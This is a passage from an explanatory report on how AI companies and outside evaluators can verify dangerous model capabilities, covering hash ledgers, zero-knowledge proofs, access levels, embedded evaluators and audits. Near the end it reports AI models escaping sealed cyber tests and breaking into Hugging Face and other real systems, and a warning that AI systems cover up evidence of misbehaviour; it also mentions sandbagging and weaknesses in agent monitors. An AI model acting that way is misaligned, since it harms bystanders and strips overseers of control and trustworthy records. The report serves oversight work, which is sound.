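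Selective disclosure can mislead readers even when every published result is true. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a company needs k/p attempts on average to collect k successes. Fifteen successes would take about 17 attempts if p is 90%, and 1,500 if p is 1%. Readers who see only the fifteen successes cannot tell these models apart. Hashes do not prevent this, because a company can publish hashes of a thousand documents and reveal only the best fifteen. It can even publish hashes of two opposite predictions and reveal whichever comes true.

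The remedy is to publish a hash for every attempt in a numbered list and account for each one afterwards. Suppose the list has N entries, and the company has opened s successes and f failures and left the rest sealed. The success rate is then between s/N, if every sealed entry is a failure, and (N − f)/N, if every one is a success. With 100 entries, 60 opened successes and 10 opened failures, the rate is between 60% and 90%. A company that leaves failures sealed widens this range but cannot raise its lower end.

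### The disclosure ledger

Anthropic opened a public ledger on 22 May that partly follows this approach. According to the ledger's figures, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported vulnerabilities in 680 projects. The ledger then had 7,349 entries, including some flaws that the company had not yet reported.

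Each entry is a 512-bit SHA-3 hash of a document about one flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document includes the project's name, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw, any severity ratings that existed at the time, and a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic can therefore reveal the description while keeping the demonstration secret, and the inner hash still prevents it from substituting another demonstration later. The listed contents do not include a random value, so secrecy again depends on the text being hard to guess.

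| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic reports the flaw | The hash and the date of commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw and the sealed document |
| Withdrawn before being revealed | The hash and the date of commitment, struck through |
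| Withdrawn after being revealed | Usually everything, with the date of withdrawal and any recorded reason |

Anthropic says it never removes a hash. It also keeps entries that turn out to duplicate its own findings, and marks them as duplicates. But it sometimes withdraws a published report, and the public then has the hash without the document needed to check it.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) describes a flaw in a data-compression library. Trail of Bits, a security firm, confirmed the flaw and rated it high severity. The library's maintainers received the report on 27 March and released a patch the same day. Anthropic dates its commitment, a hash of the document, to 9 April and the reveal to 17 August. Anyone can download the document, hash it and compare the result. But a match cannot prove that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the patch, because even by the company's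 own dates the hash came later.

The ledger was not public until 22 May. Anthropic says the commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed a hash. Outsiders can rely on a commitment only from the day someone outside the company could have saved a copy.

A company can make later tampering easier to detect by chaining its entries. After adding the i-th hash, cᵢ, it publishes a running value hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ), where H is a hash function. Deleting or altering an old entry changes every running value from that point on, so an outsider who saved only the latest value could detect the change. Anthropic publishes a single hash of the data behind each dated update. This helps people who have kept earlier updates for comparison, but a chain would let them keep fewer records.

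The ledger does not replace the fifteen hashes from April, which can be checked only against the original files. For example, the ledger lists a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, that lets a customer's machine write outside its permitted memory on the host. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a very similar flaw in a virtual machine monitor they did not name. It may be the same flaw, but the ledger's hash is of a different document and uses a longer version of SHA-3, so revealing that document would not verify the April hash.

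### What outsiders learned from it

The ledger did little to satisfy critics in its early weeks. On 8 June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic, by withholding details, was asking people to trust it. A day later, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) found that ten flaws had passed the company's 90-day limit without being revealed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

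Anthropic's time limit for publishing vulnerability details was hard to determine. Garrity pointed to two passages in the company's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, that seemed to conflict. In one, the company aimed to publish details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. In the other, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. It could also grant extensions. Waiting after a patch makes sense because users need time to install it, but outsiders can hold a company to a deadline only if they can calculate it.

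Anthropic added many more entries to the ledger in late August. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, then counted 2,736, including 202 fixed flaws, 245 withdrawn entries and two duplicates. Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as the ledger. Garrity also argued that the number of withdrawn entries cast doubt on the company's claim that outside firms had confirmed 91.4% of the findings they reviewed. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the document and issues a new hash, so a withdrawn entry may still describe a real flaw.

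In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals. It said it had stopped counting many of the flaws it had reported because they were duplicates of its own findings. If it had published fifteen separate hashes instead, outsiders would have had no totals to question.

By November Anthropic had comparisons between the model's severity ratings and those of outside firms for 1,868 flaws, up from 198 in April. The ratings matched exactly in 88.0% of cases, almost the same share as before. Agreement was much lower for the 302 flaws the model rated as critical, of which the outside firms gave only 170, or 56%, the same rating. The April announcement had used the overall rate of agreement to project more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities, and that projection now looks too high.

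Maintainers were more sceptical than the firms. Garrity found that, among the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated by late August, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that projects often have their own severity rules, which the model does not see. That may explain much of the gap, but a flaw that maintainers consider minor is still weaker evidence of a dangerous ability.

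The ledger's main weakness as a record of failure is that it lists only findings, so a run that finds nothing leaves no entry. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, about five times the number of entries. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real, but they looked at the most severe ones first. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without this review. Outsiders can use the ledger to judge the quality of what Anthropic reported, but not to calculate how often the model fails when asked to attack a program. To make that calculation possible, Anthropic would have to commit to each run before it knew the result.

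### Mathematics as public evidence

Some results can be checked as soon as they are published. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with a model it had not released, some of them with machine-checked proofs. For a machine-checked proof, someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Readers have to trust the checking program, which many people have examined, and confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but they don't have to trust OpenAI or understand the model.

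A machine-checked proof is better evidence than a sealed hash, because anyone can confirm at once that the result is correct. If the problem had been open for years, the proof also shows somebody has done something hard. But the proof does not show how much human mathematicians contributed. 722 successes imply little about the model's success rate unless readers know how many problems it tried.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose take longer to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented in November, using an unreleased version of Claude, should count as a claim until number theorists have checked it or someone has verified it with a proof checker. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a reviewer's questions then exposed a serious gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor did not repair it until September 1994. If the Riemann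 proof is correct, it will be strong evidence that Anthropic has a model with great mathematical ability, even though nobody outside the company can use that model.

Proving a famous theorem would not show that a model can break into a power station. People may reasonably suspect that a model with that ability is also good at finding flaws in software, but that suspicion cannot establish that the model has crossed a particular threshold.

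### Why dangerous abilities are harder to show

Publishing a correct theorem harms nobody, but attackers can use a working exploit once it is published. A company can reduce this risk by waiting until the software's maintainers have released a patch, but many users take months to install patches, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Waiting also delays the evidence, perhaps until other companies have similar models.

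Anthropic tried to get around this by showing exploits for old flaws in Linux. It gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Carlini and colleagues then described two of the exploits in detail. Both used flaws that developers had patched more than a year earlier and needed a permission that well-secured machines do not give ordinary users.

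These precautions made the examples safer but less convincing, because the model might have read about the old flaws during training. In a few cases it did refer to published instructions for exploiting them. The model could not have read about a previously unknown flaw, but a company cannot safely describe one.

Biology is harder still, because nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen the way software makers patch a program. A workable method for making such a pathogen may therefore never become safe to publish. An ability to speed up AI research presents a different difficulty, because its products are better training methods, which a company would want to keep from rivals even if they were harmless.

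In a few cases, an answer can prove an ability without revealing the method. RSA Laboratories, an American cryptography company, ran a contest from 1991 to 2007 in which people tried to factor very large numbers. Anyone could check a winner's factors by multiplying them. Evaluators could set a similar test for simulated attacks by hiding a random code deep inside a practice network and publishing a commitment to it. A company whose model retrieved the code could publish the code without describing the attack. The public would still have to trust that the evaluators hadn't leaked the code and that the company hadn't used human hackers.

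### Proving that a flaw exists without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it deals more directly with the possibility that a sealed file is empty. For a flaw in a public program P, the statement might be "I know an input x that makes P read memory it should not", and the prover keeps x secret.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for making such proofs about real programs. The tool turns a run of the program into a very long set of equations, which have a solution only if each step of the run follows from the one before and the run ends in the forbidden act. The prover then demonstrates that it knows a solution without revealing it. The team produced proofs for flaws in older versions of widely used software, including Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that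 had let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory.

The work needed to make a proof grows with the number of steps the program takes. A processor can carry out billions of steps in a second, and the prover has to account for them in equations, so making the proof takes far longer than running the program. Cheesecloth reduces the work by calculating in advance whatever does not depend on the secret input. It also reveals some information about which parts of the program ran, which saves more time but gives attackers a hint about where to look.

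Even a proof that revealed nothing else would have to name the program. That matters more now than it did in 2023, because a well-equipped attacker who learns that a program has a serious flaw can use an AI model to search for it. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than many companies pay for a single security audit. A prover could instead show that at least one program on a long list has a flaw, which would help attackers less but require more computation.

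The proof also doesn't show who found the flaw. A company could buy a flaw from a human researcher and still prove that it knows an input that triggers the flaw. To show that a particular model found the input, the proof would have to cover the model's calculations as well as the program's, and a large model performs trillions of operations for every few words it writes.

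## How can outside evaluators confirm a capability in private?

An outside evaluator who can use an unreleased model can learn things that a sealed file or a finished proof doesn't show, such as how often the model failed and whether a person helped it. Other people still can't repeat the test, so they have to rely on the evaluator's account. The evaluator needs only fairly modest access to show that a model has a particular dangerous capability, but far more to find out what else the company has in its laboratory.

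### From the agreement to the published statement

A developer may think its unreleased model can take over a practice network unaided and invite an evaluator to confirm this. The developer usually chooses when to do so, and evaluators who aren't invited have no findings to report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

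The developer and the evaluator first agree on what claim to test, what access the evaluator will have, and what it may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers typically settle these terms in confidential contracts, so readers of the result may not know what the evaluator agreed to leave out. The agreement also has to quote the capability threshold word for word, because companies revise their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has dropped the words "significantly help" from its threshold for novel weapons, which now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. An evaluator could therefore find that the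 same model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an API, which carries prompts and answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. To measure what the model can do, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the filters on prompts and answers switched off. A second test with the safeguards on shows only what an ordinary customer could get from the model. The evaluator also has to trust that the API connects to the model named in the agreement, and developers may keep changing a model during testing.

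Evaluators also need enough time and computing power. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A small computing budget can also hide what a model can do, as it may have in the UK institute's test of Mythos Preview.

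Reading the model's reasoning during elicitation can show the evaluator whether the model failed at a task or declined to try. The result is less reliable if the developer withholds better supporting software, or if it can see the tasks, since it could then train the model on them before the next test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the prompts used by the evaluator, AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded.

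Scoring is easy if the task is to retrieve a hidden code, but harder if experts must judge how useful the model's help was. Either way, the evaluator needs rules on cheating and human help, and a record of every attempt. Long tests produce more text than people can read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

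The developer usually reads the evaluator's draft report before publication. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's policy. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky details, and never ties payment to the result. It is reasonable to let a developer remove the details of a working attack, but letting it block the whole report is much more damaging, because readers would then see only the results that suited the company.

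Finally, the evaluator publishes a statement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what the statement should disclose: the system, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. These details matter because results may not apply in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the conditions of the test. It is therefore more useful to report that a model took over one undefended network in four of ten attempts than to report that it is capable of cyberattacks.

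### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels and match them to the EU code's standard of "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last column gives the claim an evaluator could reasonably make.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What the evaluator can claim |
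|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and reasoning; versions without safeguards | System prompt, outline of training topics, description of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | The model did this in our tests, and we found no other obvious danger |
| AL2 | Training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A firmer estimate of how well the model does this, including after further training |
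| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal activity; custom forms of training | Full internal reports and transcripts, details of training data | More than 20 business days | The best available estimate of the model's upper limit, and a check on the developer's own results |

On the paper's interpretation, the EU code requires at least AL1. An evaluator with only a week falls short of that level, however good the access is otherwise.

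Log-probabilities show why AL2 gives firmer estimates. A model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a dangerous answer is five tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 20%. The chance of the whole answer is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 3,125 attempts on average to see the answer once, but one who can see the log-probabilities can calculate the chance directly. This calculation works well for short, fixed answers but poorly for a cyberattack, which can succeed in too many ways to list.

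Training the model on the evaluator's own data can reveal abilities that prompts miss. At AL3, an evaluator can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted such methods on a closed model. In November, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would do so on its premises.

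Developers have reason to hesitate, because an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a record of successful attacks on the safeguards would be a target for theft. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with monitored connections, on-site work and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach".

For marking a capability, though, AL1 may be enough to establish the most important result. Deeper access matters most when the model fails. If the model takes over the practice network in front of a competent evaluator, deeper access would make the finding more precise but would not change it.

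### What an audit can say about the company

Brundage and colleagues ask more broadly how much confidence outsiders can have in a whole company's safety and security claims. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Evidence | An example of what the auditor could claim | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API; mostly the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
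| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access, internal records, staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
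| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The two scales overlap but use terms differently. AAL-1 includes some access to the model's raw scores for each token, which Charnock and colleagues would count as more than basic access. An auditor at AAL-1 may also work for less than the 20 business days that AL1 requires.

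The main danger at the lower levels is that an auditor can examine a developer's best-known model carefully, report on it accurately and still miss a more dangerous one elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". It arises because a developer has many models at once, including early versions, customer-specific versions and internal tools. An AAL-1 audit could mark a capability by establishing that Model X can carry out a cyberattack, but rivals could not learn from it whether the company also had a Model Y that was a year ahead.

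In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment began soon. They compared AAL-4 to verifying arms-control treaties, and it would depend partly on sealed hardware.

### Who does the testing

Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms all test unreleased models. None of those below can force a developer to provide one.

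| Evaluator | Independence | Funding | Legal power to demand access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the British government | Taxpayers | None | Subject to its agreements and government policy; it published its Mythos results in detail |
| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the US Department of Commerce | Taxpayers | None | Subject to its agreements and government policy |
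| METR | Nonprofit, but depends on developers for access | Mainly donors | None | Broad at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
| Commercial testers, such as Irregular and Accenture | Developers are customers or business partners | Usually developers | None | Depends on the contract |

The two government institutes do not need a developer's money, and they can draw on colleagues with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes their voluntary agreements with OpenAI. From May 2025 the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools unavailable to the public. But the institutes answer to governments that may want to promote a national company or keep a finding secret.

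In June 2026 OpenAI said it would let federal agencies assess its leading models before public release, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026). Taken literally, this promise does not cover models that the company never intends to release, which are the ones for which a private demonstration matters most.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with developers. They also want to avoid concentrating power over AI in governments. Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in the answer because they work for organisations that could carry out such audits, but governments do have trouble hiring enough specialists.

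METR is in a stronger financial position than most nonprofits, having reported in August 2026 about $71 million in new commitments over six months. This makes it less dependent on developers' money, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models, and they could refuse it access after a harsh report. METR is also a target for attackers, who stole one of its access keys in 2026. METR said the key worked only for public models and that it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

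Commercial testers face the most direct conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Financial auditing supports their case. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They would require someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

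### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic carried out much of its pledge on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to a colleague. It withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, in general, the design of its models, since METR also works with other developers. METR may publish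 its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it finds a redaction excessive.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like those in the highest tier, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who learns only that "an independent evaluator" examined a Claude model therefore doesn't know whether Anthropic could have blocked publication of the results.

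OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, and the last two also specialise in testing AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, provides much of the detail. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

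The assessors have less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of a team, and it can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

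Some of the terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Thezvi, who thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise, still considers the four assessors well chosen and their work valuable.

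Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what a spokesperson called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will hear less from them, even where contracts allow interviews.

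OpenAI's first assessments deal with whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None is designed to confirm a dangerous capability. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. METR's terms with Anthropic are better suited to marking dangerous capabilities, because METR could state publicly that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold.

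SB 315, an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Transformer points out that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a cyber test that its plan promised before internal use of a new model, but a company whose plan promises no such test can pass its audit while using a model that nobody has tested for cyber ability.

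### Vouching for what readers cannot see

Some evidence has to be kept from the public no matter who examines it. In those cases, an evaluator can read the full report and tell the public whether the parts left out of the published version matter. METR has done this with Anthropic's risk reports since 2025.

For its first review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026 it read an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of the report and discussed in them what Anthropic had redacted from the public text. The second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

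METR applied the same idea to four companies at once in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which confidential evidence the public report disclosed, but METR said they had no editorial control. METR also said in the public report that its conclusions did not depend on any important redacted information, except where noted.

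Such a statement reduces what readers have to take on trust. They need only trust METR's judgement that no redacted page contains a fact that would overturn the conclusion, rather than being left to wonder whether one does. METR would damage its reputation if a leak later proved it wrong.

The method works less well for evidence left out of the report, because readers can ask about a visible redaction but cannot see an omission. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

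Anthropic's August report contained a redacted incident that the company's own model, Claude, had assessed. According to The Next Web, Claude's assessment was that the incident was important and that Anthropic could publish it in some form. If Anthropic disclosed this result, that is somewhat to its credit, but a developer's own model is no substitute for an outside reader.

Biologists have tried a different arrangement that lets more than one outsider check the evidence. Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* in 2025 on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and withheld the data and code that could have helped someone cause harm. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it would be to release. It checks applicants' identities and their reasons for wanting the material, and approved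 applicants sign agreements that include secrecy terms. Under the arrangement, material that stops being dangerous can be released, and another trusted organisation can take over if the nonprofit can't continue.

A similar archive could hold the full transcripts of a private AI demonstration. Experts from rival developers and several governments could read them under the same rules, instead of relying on one evaluator's summary. If each reader knew who else had access, the archive would have some of the same effect as showing the evidence to everyone in one room. The custodian would have to be independent of the developer and have strong enough security that the archive did not become an attractive target for anyone seeking attack instructions.

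### When the test reaches real systems

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI models left the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Transformer reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had removed their safeguards for the test.

Claude models also reached the open internet from cyber tests that Anthropic had believed were sealed, and entered outside organisations' systems. At Irregular, a commercial tester, a configuration error gave an OpenAI model internet access, and the model entered a real website. OpenAI said that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, paused the tests and told those affected. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment.

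California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that claim yet. Reporting rules may not cover such events. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy researcher quoted by Transformer, thought the break-in would seemingly not have been reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

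The break-in at Hugging Face was in one respect the closest thing AI has had to an overt test, because the victim had evidence of it on its own computers. It showed more convincingly than any test on a practice network that the models could get into a real company's systems. But the public learned from OpenAI which models were responsible, and the break-in harmed a bystander.

A private demonstration can therefore cause the harm it is meant to warn about. The risk is highest in the most informative tests, where evaluators remove the safeguards, supply good tools and push the model to do its best. Before starting, they need to cut the test network off from outside systems and have someone who did not build it confirm that it is isolated. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the test at once. Evaluators should keep their records where the model cannot alter them, because METR warned in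 October that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Monitoring alone is not enough, since an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents when they spent three weeks attacking it.

Containment makes it harder for the evaluator to stay independent. A small nonprofit is unlikely to have a facility as secure as a leading developer's, so the most dangerous tests will probably take place on the developer's premises and computers. The evaluator then relies on the developer for the model, the network and the records of the test. Testing elsewhere would reduce that reliance, but it would put a dangerous model, or remote access to one without safeguards, in a place that may be easier to break into.

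## How can a test be verified when both sides keep secrets?

An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers usually has to let the developer see the test questions. The evaluator could avoid this by running a copy of the model elsewhere, but developers rarely allow it, because anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without permission. A rival company or foreign government that sees neither the weights nor the questions still wants assurance that the announced score came from that model on that test.

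Evaluators hide their questions so that developers can't train models on them, but questions sent through an API can still end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for about half of the 31 models it examined. A developer can agree by contract not to record the questions, but outsiders can't easily check whether it complied.

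Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads since the 1990s. They developed two solutions, each with a close counterpart in AI. One is a sealed instrument that shows only pass or fail, and the other is a protocol in which the inspector never measures anything secret.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed nuclear weapons, which inspectors could tally by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would need a way to tell real warheads from fakes. Otherwise, a country could hand over decoys for dismantling and keep its weapons. But inspectors can't just take an image of a warhead, because the image would reveal secrets of its design.

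An information barrier is a sealed instrument that takes a secret measurement, analyses it and shows only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system of this general type. It confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within agreed limits.

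The warhead's owner must be sure that such an instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and therefore harder for either side to check. They proposed a protocol in which no instrument records the secret, and developed it further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

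The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one that the inspector has picked from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into a set of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. Before the inspection, the owner secretly "preloads" each detector with neutron counts. The owner chooses each preload so that, added to the reading from a genuine warhead, it makes an agreed total. Suppose that there are three detectors and the agreed total is 1,000:

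| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 300 | 800 | 450 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,200** | **1,000** |

With a genuine warhead, every detector shows 1,000, the same count an empty detector would show with nothing in front of the beam. The inspector could have predicted that reading, so they learn nothing about the design. The fake lets more neutrons through in the middle, so the second detector shows 1,200.

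Real counts vary at random. A count that averages N has a standard deviation of √N, which is about 32 for an average of 1,000, so a count of 1,200 is more than six standard deviations too high. The random variation doesn't reveal the design either, because when two independent counts of this kind are added, the spread of the total depends only on its average. An inspector could not use the variation to work out how much of the 1,000 came from the preload and how much from the warhead.

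An owner could cheat by preparing a set of detectors to match the fake, with the middle one preloaded with 200 instead of 400. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which set to use with which object. If the owner brings one honest set and one doctored set, the inspector will pair the doctored set with the genuine warhead half the time, and its middle detector will show 800. The owner's chance of going undetected for k rounds is (1/2)^k, or about 3% after five. A cheating owner also risks exposing secrets, because uneven readings reveal something about the objects.

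Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. With an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles, an identical pattern passed without being revealed, and the team could detect patterns that differed significantly.

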